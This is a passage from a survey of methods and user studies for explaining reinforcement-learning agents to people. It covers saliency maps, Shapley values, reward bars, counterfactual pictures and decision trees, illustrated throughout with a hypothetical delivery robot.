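All four differences were statistically significant, although the destination scores leave out six participants because of a data-processing error. The people who saw animations also taught better, all bringing their robot to 100% success with fewer demonstrations. In the other group, six people taught for all ten rounds, and four of them never reached 100%. One person in that group said they "saw no change" in the percentage, "so I gave up".

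But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they understood what the robot had learned. They also didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the robot, their opinion of their own teaching, or how mentally demanding they found the task. Each person had experienced only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, the ratings didn't reflect a real difference in what people had learned.

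The study compares explanations during training with no explanations, because the comparison group saw animations only after the last prediction test. It therefore doesn't show that explanations work better during training than afterwards. The other group watched animations after every round, including the last, so they had just seen the finished robot when they took the final test. A third group that watched only the five animations shown after the last round might have predicted just as well.

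The scores give some reason to suspect this. The group with animations was already ahead by 0.77 moves and 1.40 destinations after one set, and its lead was no larger at the end (0.69 and 0.90). For destinations, the lead may not have grown because a score of 4.80 out of 5 leaves little room to improve.

The groups were also predicting the behavior of different robots. If a robot succeeds from every starting point, "neither goal" is never the right answer, which leaves two possible answers instead of three. This made the destination test somewhat easier for the teachers whose robots had reached 100% success.

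The clearest advantage of explaining during training is that teachers get several chances to see what the agent is doing and can act on what they see. If the delivery robot had the light habit throughout training, an owner who watched five random states after each of ten rounds would have an 87% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 18% for a single set of five. The program wouldn't label the habit a failure, though, because the robot would still deliver its parcels in the end. Gu and colleagues' measure of success has a similar limitation, since a robot could score 100% while going to the wrong one of its two goals.

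### A summary written before the policy is complete

Teachers can also get an explanation in words. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), people taught a simulated racing car with written instructions as well as demonstrations. The system turned these into a policy in four steps:

1. The teacher writes instructions such as "Stay within the grey track".
2. A language model picks out the relevant inputs, such as the car's heading and the position of the road ahead, and describes in English how the policy should combine them.
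3. The language model turns this plan into a short program, with an initial guess for each adjustable weight.
4. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the program drives as much like the teacher's demonstrations as possible.

The teacher reads the English description from the second step as a summary of the agent's strategy. They can also watch the car drive from any starting position, and then add or remove instructions and demonstrations.

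The language model writes the summary before the weights are fitted, so the summary can't include what the agent learned from the demonstrations. It does include some fixed numbers, such as a target speed. In one generated program, the weight that links the road's position to the steering starts at 0.30. Training might raise it to 3 or reduce it to almost nothing, and the summary would still be that steering depends on the road's position. For the delivery robot, the summary might be that the decision to charge depends on the battery and the light. The owner would learn that the light could matter, which is useful, but not whether training had produced the bad habit or given the light no influence.

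At least some teachers used the summaries. In one summary, the car slowed to 25 near a sharp corner, described as "border=1". The teacher then wrote an instruction to accelerate when "border<0.4", and the language model added that condition to the program.

The study had 34 participants, most with little or no experience developing AI. Half used the full system, and the other half gave only demonstrations to an ordinary neural network. The two groups' cars were about equally fast on the training track, but the full system needed 44% less demonstration data. Its cars were faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added noise to the controls.

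These gains can't be credited to the summary, because the group that read it, unlike the other group, could also give instructions and trained a policy with a different structure. Zhu and colleagues later retrained policies on the same demonstrations, leaving out either the instructions or the structure, and the policies drove worse in both cases. No one taught with the full system minus the summary, so the summary's contribution remains unknown.

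They didn't give a prediction test either, but asked people how well they expected their car to drive. People who used the full system had higher expectations for the training track than the other group. Their cars also drove better on new tracks, but their expectations there were not significantly higher (4.5 against 3.9). Even with a summary of the policy's structure, people didn't recognise how well it would generalise.

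### Explaining what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also help its teacher by pointing out what it hasn't learned. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug past a laptop, and the distance to the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations. The teacher may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use such variation to detect possible gaps in what the robot has learned. The robot then tells the teacher, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

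In a test of this idea on a real robot arm, 12 people each gave demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for them without any context, after showing what it had learned so far, or after naming the gap in what it had learned. The researchers made sure that it always named the right gap. The new demonstrations raised the score for the robot's estimate of what people wanted by 0.021 when the robot named the gap. They lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no context and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned. People who watched the robot often misjudged what it was unsure about.

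However, naming the gap also allowed the learning program to weight people's demonstrations on the assumption that they were concentrating on it. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the gap. The explanation changed what people demonstrated, but the robot benefited only when its program took this into account. Participants didn't find the task less demanding with the explanation, and only five of the 12 preferred it.

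*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) attaches similar explanations to preference queries, in which the robot shows two ways of doing a task and the person picks the better one. The program assumes that the person chooses option A over option B with probability

P(A) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)), where u = β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures one aspect of the behaviour, such as the distance to the laptop, and w is how much the person cares about it. The program estimates w from the person's answers. β is how much the person attends to that aspect. If the robot has asked them to concentrate on the laptop, the program sets every other β to zero and treats the choice as evidence about the laptop alone.

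Twelve people each used four versions of the system, with and without explanations and with two ways of selecting the questions. After ten questions, the robot's estimate of what people wanted was significantly better with explanations, and the benefit was larger when the system also aimed its questions at the gap. With explanations, participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and they reported less workload. But they didn't significantly prefer those versions, and one participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect compared with the others.

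Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot's owner compares an afternoon with more deliveries to one in which the battery stays fuller. If the robot has asked the owner to think only about the battery, and they pick the second afternoon, the program learns that a full battery is good but not how many deliveries the owner would give up for it. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected just one aspect, explanations helped for the first few questions. Performance then declined as the answers still gave no information about this trade-off.

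The better estimates in the user study may again depend partly on how the program interprets people's answers. The ratings of understanding were about the purpose of the questions. These two studies show that explanations can help a robot learn about its teacher. They do not show that the teacher learns about the robot, because nobody had to predict what it would do.

### Comparing saved copies of a policy

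Developers often save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and can compare them later. If the delivery robot picked up its habit between two checkpoints, then in a dark corridor with a healthy battery, the earlier copy would deliver and the later one would charge. Developers would find this difference only if they compared the copies in that situation, and could then look for its cause in the training between the two checkpoints.

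*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) presents saliency maps for agents at several stages of training. In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the untrained agent's maps were unfocused. Later maps for the part of the network that estimates future reward highlighted the upper left corner of the wall, where a tunnel lets the ball bounce around behind the wall and score quickly. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire without aiming, while fully trained ones picked out individual targets.

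The researchers made all the maps from frames of games played by fully trained agents. This makes the copies easy to compare, but an untrained agent might never reach those situations in its own games. The researchers also interpreted the maps themselves. A survey of 31 students tested whether saliency maps helped people spot an agent that relied on a planted hint, but it didn't test whether people could tell how an agent had changed. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study consistently misread saliency maps, so other people might not have reached the same conclusions about how these agents developed.

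Instead of asking which parts of the input matter, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside the network. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its training run had a million steps, with a checkpoint every thousand. For many checkpoints and each of the network's 20 main layers, the researchers fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that estimates a concept's value from a weighted sum of the layer's activity. The concepts ranged from whether a player has both bishops to how safe the king is, and a conventional chess program or a hand-written rule supplied the correct values. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe on positions it hadn't seen:

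r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the correct value for a position, g is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average correct value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always giving the average scores 0. The researchers plotted the scores for every layer and checkpoint, which showed when and in which layers a concept became easy to read from the network.

Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves also changed rapidly. A second training run developed in much the same way. At first, the number and value of each side's pieces were the main predictors of AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. King safety and the pieces' freedom to move became important only later.

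A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The delivery robot receives its distance to the next parcel as an input, so a probe could probably read that distance from its network at every checkpoint. A developer might conclude that the robot plans its charging around the next delivery, although the distance doesn't affect what it does. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, assessed how AlphaZero's style of play had changed, but he was one of the researchers. The team didn't test whether other people could learn from the plots.

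*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) used AlphaZero's training history to select complex positions, then searched for chess concepts that humans might not know. It tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply these concepts after studying examples. The training history helped to find the material, but the grandmasters were learning about chess rather than how the policy had developed.

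*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) records changes to the network's weights directly. The system draws the network as circles joined by lines, with thicker lines for connections that changed more. A second neural network learns to predict how much each training task will improve the agent, measured as the change in the agent's expected reward on that task after an update. Another program highlights the weight changes that matter most for this prediction. The system uses the predictions to choose which tasks the agent practises next.

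In a simulation of household chores, agents trained this way completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 64% and 52% for agents trained with two other methods of choosing which changes to highlight. On six simpler control tasks, each tested with three learning algorithms, adding the system improved the result in 11 of 18 cases, with 10% to 20% less training.

These experiments measured how well the agents performed, not whether a developer could learn anything from the diagrams. A thick line shows only that a connection changed. In the delivery robot's network, a developer might recognise a growing connection from the light sensor and become suspicious, but deeper in the network the same habit would appear as a change between two unlabelled circles.

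## Images, feature weights and reward bars

Suppose the delivery robot turns back to its charger in a dark corridor with its battery at 80%. Its owner could see an image of the corridor with the light highlighted, a number for the light's influence, or a chart of the rewards the robot expected from each action. Another option is a picture of the same corridor with the light on, where the robot would have kept going. Each explains the same decision but answers a different question about it.

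### Saliency maps

A program can find out which parts of the input matter by hiding them one at a time and measuring how much the policy's output changes. Greydanus and colleagues make saliency maps for Atari games in four steps:

1. Pick a point on the screen and blur the area around it.
2. Run the network on the blurred frame.
3. Score the point by how much the network's output changed.
4. Repeat this for points across the screen, and colour each area by its score.

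The score is

S = ½ Σ (z − z′)²

Here z is the number the network gives an action before it converts these numbers into probabilities, z′ is the same number for the blurred frame, and the sum is over all actions. The researchers test every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400. They blur the image instead of covering part of it with a grey square because the square's edges could themselves affect the network's output.

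The researchers tested their saliency maps on agents they had deliberately given a flaw. These agents learned to copy an expert player while a row of pixels at the top of the screen showed the expert's next move. Other agents saw random pixels there and had to learn from the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hint for the agents that relied on it. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% said that the agent without the hint had the more robust strategy. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 58.1% did. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the videos twice.

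The delivery robot has no image to blur, but a program could change one of its three readings at a time and use its Q-values as the output. In a dark corridor with a healthy battery, where the robot wrongly charges, the scores would be:

| Change | New Q-value of charging | New Q-value of delivering | New action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 5.2 | 8.0 | Deliver | 4.5 |
| Battery low | 3 | −5 | Charge | 52.4 |
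| Parcel nearer or further away | 5.2 | 5.0 | Charge | 0 |

The battery scores almost 12 times as high as the light, although only the light would change what the robot does. A low battery makes delivering much worse, which changes the Q-values a lot, but the robot was going to charge anyway. An owner who saw this map would probably conclude that the robot was responding mainly to its battery.

#### SARFA

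Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, describe the same problem in chess. Removing a player's queen makes every move worse, so older methods highlight the queen even when it has nothing to do with the move. Their own method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, a′)

It then measures Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when a feature changes. If a change lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

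The second part of the method deals with features that mainly affect other moves. In one chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the reasons for the move the program chose. SARFA measures how much the shares of the *other* actions shift relative to each other, calls this D, and computes K = 1 / (1 + D). The saliency of the feature is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

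This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

In the dark corridor, the robot's charging action has a share of 55%. Turning on the light lowers this to 6%, so Δp is 0.49. The robot has only one other action, so D is 0, K is 1 and the light's saliency is 0.66. A low battery would raise the share of charging, so SARFA doesn't count the battery as a reason for charging. For this decision, SARFA would correctly point the owner to the light as the cause.

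Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who solved 15 puzzles:

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues' method | Iyer and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.7% | 72.4% | 40.8% | 24.6% |
| Average time | 78 seconds | 67 seconds | 71 seconds | 102 seconds |

Players seem to have done worse with either of the older kinds of map than with no map. (The paper's text describes the last kind as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own figures.) But the players were solving chess problems, and nobody asked them about the program. If the maps explained the winning move, a good one worked as a hint about where to look. This is different from learning how an agent behaves, and people consistently misread SARFA maps in the goal identification study by Towers and colleagues.

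### Feature weights

A saliency map made by changing one feature at a time can miss features that work together. If the robot's battery is low and the corridor is dark, changing either reading alone leaves the robot charging, so a map based only on its actions would show neither reading as important.

Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of features. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who worked together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply them to policies by treating the features as the players and the probability of an action as the payoff. The weight of feature i is

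φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every set C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and n is the total number of features. v(C) is the probability of the action when only the features in C are known. The program calculates it by averaging the policy's probabilities over the states the agent visits that match those known features. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the probability, and averaging over every possible order.

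For the robot in a dark corridor with a healthy battery, the probability of charging is 24% before any reading is revealed, because it charges in 24% of all visited states. Revealing the battery first lowers this to 5%, and revealing the light then raises it to 100%, so the light adds 95 points. If the light comes first, it adds 76 points and the battery adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the light contributes 85.5 points and the battery −9.5, which together account for the rise from 24% to 100%. The distance to the parcel contributes zero, assuming it is unrelated to the other two readings.

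| The robot charges because | Battery's weight | Light's weight |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is low (light on) | +78 | −2 |
| The light is off (battery healthy) | −9.5 | +85.5 |
| Either reason would be enough | +38 | +38 |

An owner who looked at the right decision could see the bad habit in these weights, but the weights don't show how the two readings combine. In the last situation, a robot that charged only when the battery was low *and* the light was off would give weights of 42 and 57. The owner's robot gives 38 and 38, and few owners could tell from those numbers that it follows a different rule.

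The weights also depend on where the robot works. If the lights were off half the time, the weights for charging with a low battery in a lit corridor would change from 78 and −2 to 60 and −20, even though the policy and the situation would be the same.

Correlated features can also distort the weights. If parcels tended to be far away when the battery was low, distance would get some of the credit for charging even though the policy ignores it. SHAP, a popular software package for computing these weights, prevents this by treating features as independent, but it then considers combinations that never occur. Computing time is also a problem because the number of combinations doubles with each feature, from eight with three features to over a million with 20. Programs therefore have to estimate the values for large inputs, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025)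 points out.

#### Influence on actions and on results

A feature can strongly influence an agent's actions without improving its performance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives the example of an agent at a junction where both routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign gets a large weight because it determines the turn, but the agent would arrive just as soon without it.

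Researchers had tried to measure a feature's usefulness by applying Shapley values to the agent's estimate of future reward. Beechey and colleagues use a small grid to show why this fails. The agent should always go north, and it expects 8 points from the bottom row and 9 from the row above. If it doesn't know which row it is in, it expects the average, 8.5. Learning that it is in the bottom row lowers this estimate by half a point, so its vertical position gets a weight of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 points from there whether or not it knew its position, so the weight explains the agent's predicted reward, not its action or the reward it earns.

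They therefore calculate a separate set of weights from the reward the agent would earn if it had to act without certain features. For the delivery robot, the light would have a large weight for the decision to charge in the dark and a small one for performance. An owner who saw both weights would have good reason to suspect that charging in the dark is a useless habit.

### Reward bars

Weights and saliency maps show which inputs affected a decision, but not what the agent expected to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, make this visible by giving the agent each kind of reward separately during training. The agent learns one Q-value for each kind, c, and these add up to the usual total:

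Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A chart then shows one bar for each part. At low battery, the delivery robot's bars would have these values:

| | Parcels | Battery failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | +4 | −1 | 3 |
| Deliver | +6 | −11 | −5 |
| Advantage of charging | −2 | +10 | +8 |

The owner can see that the robot charges because it predicts that doing so will lose 2 points on parcels but avoid a 10-point loss from battery failures. A saliency map would highlight the battery reading, but it might look much the same if the robot charged because it earned points for being plugged in.

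However, the bars don't show which readings the robot used. When the light goes off in a corridor where the battery is healthy, the Q-value of delivering falls from 8.0 to 5.0. The bars would show whether the drop comes from a prediction of fewer parcels or of more battery failures, either of which would be a mistake. To learn that the light caused the drop, the owner would have to compare the bars for a dark corridor and a lit one, whereas a good saliency map would show it directly.

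Some tasks have many kinds of reward, such as the video game Dota 2, which has more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation by finding the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the robot, the 10 points for avoiding battery failure outweigh the 2 points of lost parcels, so avoiding battery failure is the only advantage the explanation needs. The method then finds the fewest disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary.

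#### When the bars are wrong

The bars can mislead, depending on how the agent learned them. HRA, an earlier method, trains each part as if it were the agent's only goal. The robot's parcel bar would show the reward it expects if it always does what is best for parcels from then on, and its battery bar the reward it expects if it always protects its battery. The robot can't do both, so the bars would add up to a total it can't achieve.

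Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with gold and treasure. An agent trained with HRA stood right below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its bars predicted rewards for both the gold and the treasure if it stayed in the game, whereas taking the treasure would end the game at once. The researchers' own method updates every part using the same next action, the one with the highest *total* Q-value. They prove that in small environments the bars converge to the correct values.

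Another method, a variant of SARSA, estimates how much reward the agent can expect while it is still trying random actions. These are normally switched off after training, so the bars can include penalties for mistakes that the finished agent never makes.

### Maps and bars together

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with reward bars. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack one of four areas at each decision, and recruited 124 students with no training in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. Participants predicted each of the agent's 14 choices before seeing any explanation of it. At the end they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

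Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the two that saw bars did significantly better than the two that didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps fell short of significance (p = 0.086). The bars may account for most of the improvement, with too few people in each group to show it, so the result doesn't establish that people need both explanations.

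People's written responses suggest the same thing. About half the participants saw bars, but 36 of the 46 who mentioned that the agent tries to maximise its score were in that half. The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's estimates. It predicted heavy penalties for hurting its allies even when it was attacking enemies, because it had learned with SARSA and its estimates included random attacks on its own side. All eight people who noticed that the agent was "paranoid" about this had seen bars.

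The maps seemed most useful for showing that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

The explanations didn't reliably help people predict the agent. At four of the 14 decisions, at least three-quarters of the group with no explanation predicted correctly. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these three, the agent simply attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant without explanations guessed this, while one with both weighed the agent's own health against several other factors and got it wrong. At the decisions that went against most people's intuition, every group scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. Seeing both explanations also added more time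 than maps and bars added separately, combined, and people who saw both accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time.

### Stories read into saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the network's output is sensitive to, but the viewer has to infer why. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that researchers make these inferences too freely. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In 40 of them, researchers proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, beyond describing where it was "looking". They ran further experiments for only three of the 46. Some claims couldn't be tested, such as the claim that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

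To test such stories, Atrey and colleagues changed the game itself and checked whether the maps changed as the story predicted. They tried this on three patterns:

- *The tunnel in Breakout.* Maps often highlight the gap in the wall of bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the gap when it moves. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the highlight became stronger or weaker depending on the location, even when they moved the ball and paddle too.
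- *The score in Amidar, a maze game.* The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player, which suggests that the agent uses the score to find its way. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it random or had it count down. The agent played worse to varying degrees, but the brightness of the score hardly changed.
- *Enemies in Amidar.* Enemies seemed to light up when they came close, as if the agent were watching for danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed little or no relationship between brightness and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

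They conclude that saliency maps are useful for coming up with ideas about an agent but can't confirm them.

The three results don't all count against the maps in the same way. In Breakout, the network may respond to one part of the screen rather than to tunnels in general, in which case the map was accurate and only the interpretation was wrong. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the score mattered, since changing it affected how the agent played, but the brightness didn't show how the agent used it. With the enemies, people had seen a pattern that wasn't there. The experiments also used one type of agent, which the researchers say they chose arbitrarily, so other agents might have passed. Greydanus and colleagues' planted hint shows that a map can identify a real cause, although they already knew what to look for.

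Suppose a SARFA map highlighted the light, and the delivery robot's owner took this to mean that the robot needs light to see. The owner could test this by having the robot deliver in the dark, where it would do as well as usual.

Later researchers tried to test the maps without relying on anyone's interpretation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applies two tests. The first scrambles what the network has learned and checks whether the map changes, since a map that stays the same can't be showing what the agent learned. The second checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. A map that passes both tests can still mislead people, because neither test measures how people interpret it.

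These tests have problems too. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which deals with medical images, the results of tests that alter pixels depend on how large an area the tester changes and what replaces it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that researchers typically still make maps of a few decisions by one agent and interpret them by eye. It identified only two earlier studies that analysed such maps systematically.

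### Pictures of what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) consider this format better suited to non-experts than saliency maps, partly because it gives people something they can act on. If the delivery robot's owner were shown the dark corridor with its light on and the word "deliver", they would know to turn on the light.

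For agents that play video games, a program has to generate the picture. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, adapted a technique that turns photographs of horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. They sorted game frames by the action the agent took in each one, then trained a network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. During training, the network had to meet three demands:

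- The new frame must look like a real frame from the game.
- A second network, which has learned to guess the agent's action from a frame, must classify it as the desired action.
- Converting the new frame back must restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The second demand relies on an imitation of the agent, so the real agent may choose a different action. When the researchers gave generated frames to three Ms. Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method. With five possible actions, the newer method's rate is well above chance, but someone who changed a scene to match such a frame would often not get the intended action.

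People still learned from the pictures. In a study with 81 participants, everyone saw five important moments for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One group also saw a new kind of generated picture for each moment, another saw an older kind, and the third saw none. Participants then named the objects that mattered most to each agent, for up to one point per agent. The average score out of 3 was 1.65 with the new pictures, 1.18 with the older ones and 0.8 with none. The group with the new pictures scored significantly higher than each of the other two.

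The study's exclusion rules may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded anyone who never looked at the generated pictures, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. The first rule couldn't apply to the group without pictures, which kept all 30 participants. The group with the new pictures kept only 23, who may have been more careful on average.

The pictures didn't help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn a lot of points by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more. People who saw the new pictures were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and people who saw the older ones were significantly less satisfied. Several complained about visual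 flaws.

#### Working backwards from the right action

In the coffee experiment, Singh and colleagues used a different method to generate the pictures that more than doubled the share of correct diagnoses. Their agent has a *world model*, a network that predicts what the world will look like after an action. They trained a second network on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts what the world looked like *before* an action. When a user names the action they wanted, the first network predicts the result, and the second works backwards from that result to the scene the agent would have expected. The user then looks for differences between this scene and the real one.

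The benefit varied a great deal between the four kinds of failure:

| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the agent needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Removed an object the agent needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Blocked an object the agent needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |

The two groups spent about the same time on each failure, between three and a half and four minutes, so the better answers didn't come from longer study.

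These pictures depend on what the agent experienced in training. Each agent had trained in a world that never changed, so any difference between the expected scene and the real one indicated the researchers' interference. In a more varied world, the networks could select from many possible earlier scenes, and the pictures might differ from reality in ways unrelated to the failure. Singh and colleagues also warn that the networks may predict poorly in situations the agent rarely encountered.

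The last failure in the table is the most similar to the delivery robot's, because the agent depended on something irrelevant to its task. Almost no participants found the cause without the pictures, and nearly three-quarters still missed it with them. People may rule out an irrelevant object even when the explanation shows that it has changed. Similarly, the robot's owner might see a picture of a lit corridor and not suspect that the light caused the failure.

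## Text, rules and decision trees

The delivery robot's owner, shown a picture of a lit corridor, has to notice the light and work out that it matters. Text can make this explicit: "The robot is charging because the light is off. With the light on, it would deliver." Rules and decision trees are also explicit, and they can cover the whole policy.

Most studies that compare formats, such as reward bars and saliency maps, also change what the explanation contains. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023) avoids this by presenting one policy in four forms.

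### One policy in four forms

The policy controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The researchers represented it as a decision tree and derived the other three forms from that tree. The delivery robot's tree would look like this:

```
Battery below 30%?
├── yes: charge
└── no: Is the light on?
        ├── yes: deliver
        └── no: charge
```

The second form is a program:

```
if battery < 30:
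    charge
else:
    if light_on:
        deliver
    else:
        charge
```

The third is text from a template, which might produce one sentence for each end point of the tree: "If the battery is below 30%, the robot charges. If the battery is not below 30% and the light is on, the robot delivers. If the battery is not below 30% and the light is not on, the robot charges." The fourth is simplified text, with plainer language and indentation. For the robot, it could be "The robot charges when its battery is low. Otherwise it delivers if the light is on and charges if the light is off", as long as "low" still means below 30%.

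All four forms give the same action in every state, so their fidelity is identical. If people predict the robot better with one of them, it must be because that form is easier to read or use.

Tambwekar and Gombolay recruited 231 people online and showed each of them one form. Participants first watched a minute of the car driving, which ended in either a crash or a successful finish. They then watched four eight-second clips, predicted what the car would do after each one by choosing from five options, and rated their confidence. Afterwards they repeated the four predictions with an explanation of the policy. The researchers measured the improvement as

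score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and each sum covers the four questions. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4 points on that question. The highest possible score is 8.

With the tree, people got an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right than with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than with the template text. Compared with the simplified text, their improvement scores were 2.5 points higher with the tree and 1.4 points higher with the program.

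The study doesn't show why trees did better, but one likely reason is that a reader can skip most of a tree. If every branch of a tree contains *d* tests, the tree has 2^d − 1 tests, and each decision uses only *d* of them. A text with one sentence for each end point repeats all the tests on the branch leading to it, so the text contains *d* × 2^d conditions. With four tests per branch, the tree has 15 tests and the text has 64 conditions. One participant who read the simplified text complained that it had separate statements for left and right when one would have been enough.

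Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, although they predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree. They found the program harder to use than any of the other forms, and one participant called it "functionally useless". None of the forms had a significant effect on trust. People who had seen the car crash viewed it less favourably than people who had seen it finish, but they used the explanations just as well.

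Tambwekar and Gombolay report that, contrary to the overall result, people with little computing experience had relatively better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science. If the other 185 had generally done better with text, scores could hardly have been highest with trees overall.

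The researchers report estimates from a statistical model instead of each group's average score, so their result for people with little experience can be read in two ways. The estimate for this group is −2.2 points for the tree compared with the simplified text, which may mean that these people did worse with the tree. If the number is instead an adjustment to the tree's overall advantage of 2.5 points, the advantage shrinks to about 0.3 points for this group but doesn't reverse.

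As in the coffee experiment, people could see the explanation while they answered, so a tree may be the best format for looking up answers but not the easiest to remember.

### Drawings and written answers

Mishra and colleagues found that people strongly preferred a visual format to text. In *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), they describe PolicyExplainer, an interface that lets users click on an agent's actions to ask about them. The program first fits a decision tree that matches the policy in at least 99% of states. It then uses the tree to answer three kinds of question:

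- *Why does the agent take this action here?* The program follows the branch for the current state and shows the conditions along it.
- *Why not another action?* It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action and shows the branches for both states.
- *When does the agent take this action?* It shows the three branches that lead to the action in the largest number of states.

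The interface draws each answer as a coloured line through the relevant features, with the range of values each feature must have. Ten graduate students in computer science, none experts in reinforcement learning, compared these drawings with written answers from an older method. All ten rated the drawings 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, and none rated the text above 5. Several found some of the written answers too long and gave up on them.

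A difference that consistent is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people. But the written answers listed every condition under which the agent would take the action, while the drawings showed only one branch or the three most common ones. The students may have preferred the drawings because they contained less information, and might have liked a short text just as much. They also decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and the researchers did not test whether they were right.

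Shorter answers can also hide the fact that the delivery robot's charging depends partly on the light. If the owner asked why it was charging at 22% battery, PolicyExplainer would show only the battery condition, while a text that listed every condition for charging would also include the light.

One of the agents the students explored was a robot that could carry two boxes but only ever picked up one at a time. All ten students found this agent the most interesting and said that the explanations helped them understand it, though the researchers didn't test this either. Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines also tried the interface, mainly with an agent that recommends HIV drugs. They found the interface easier to understand than the text, and two said that being able to ask questions helped them consider alternatives.

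### When format makes no difference

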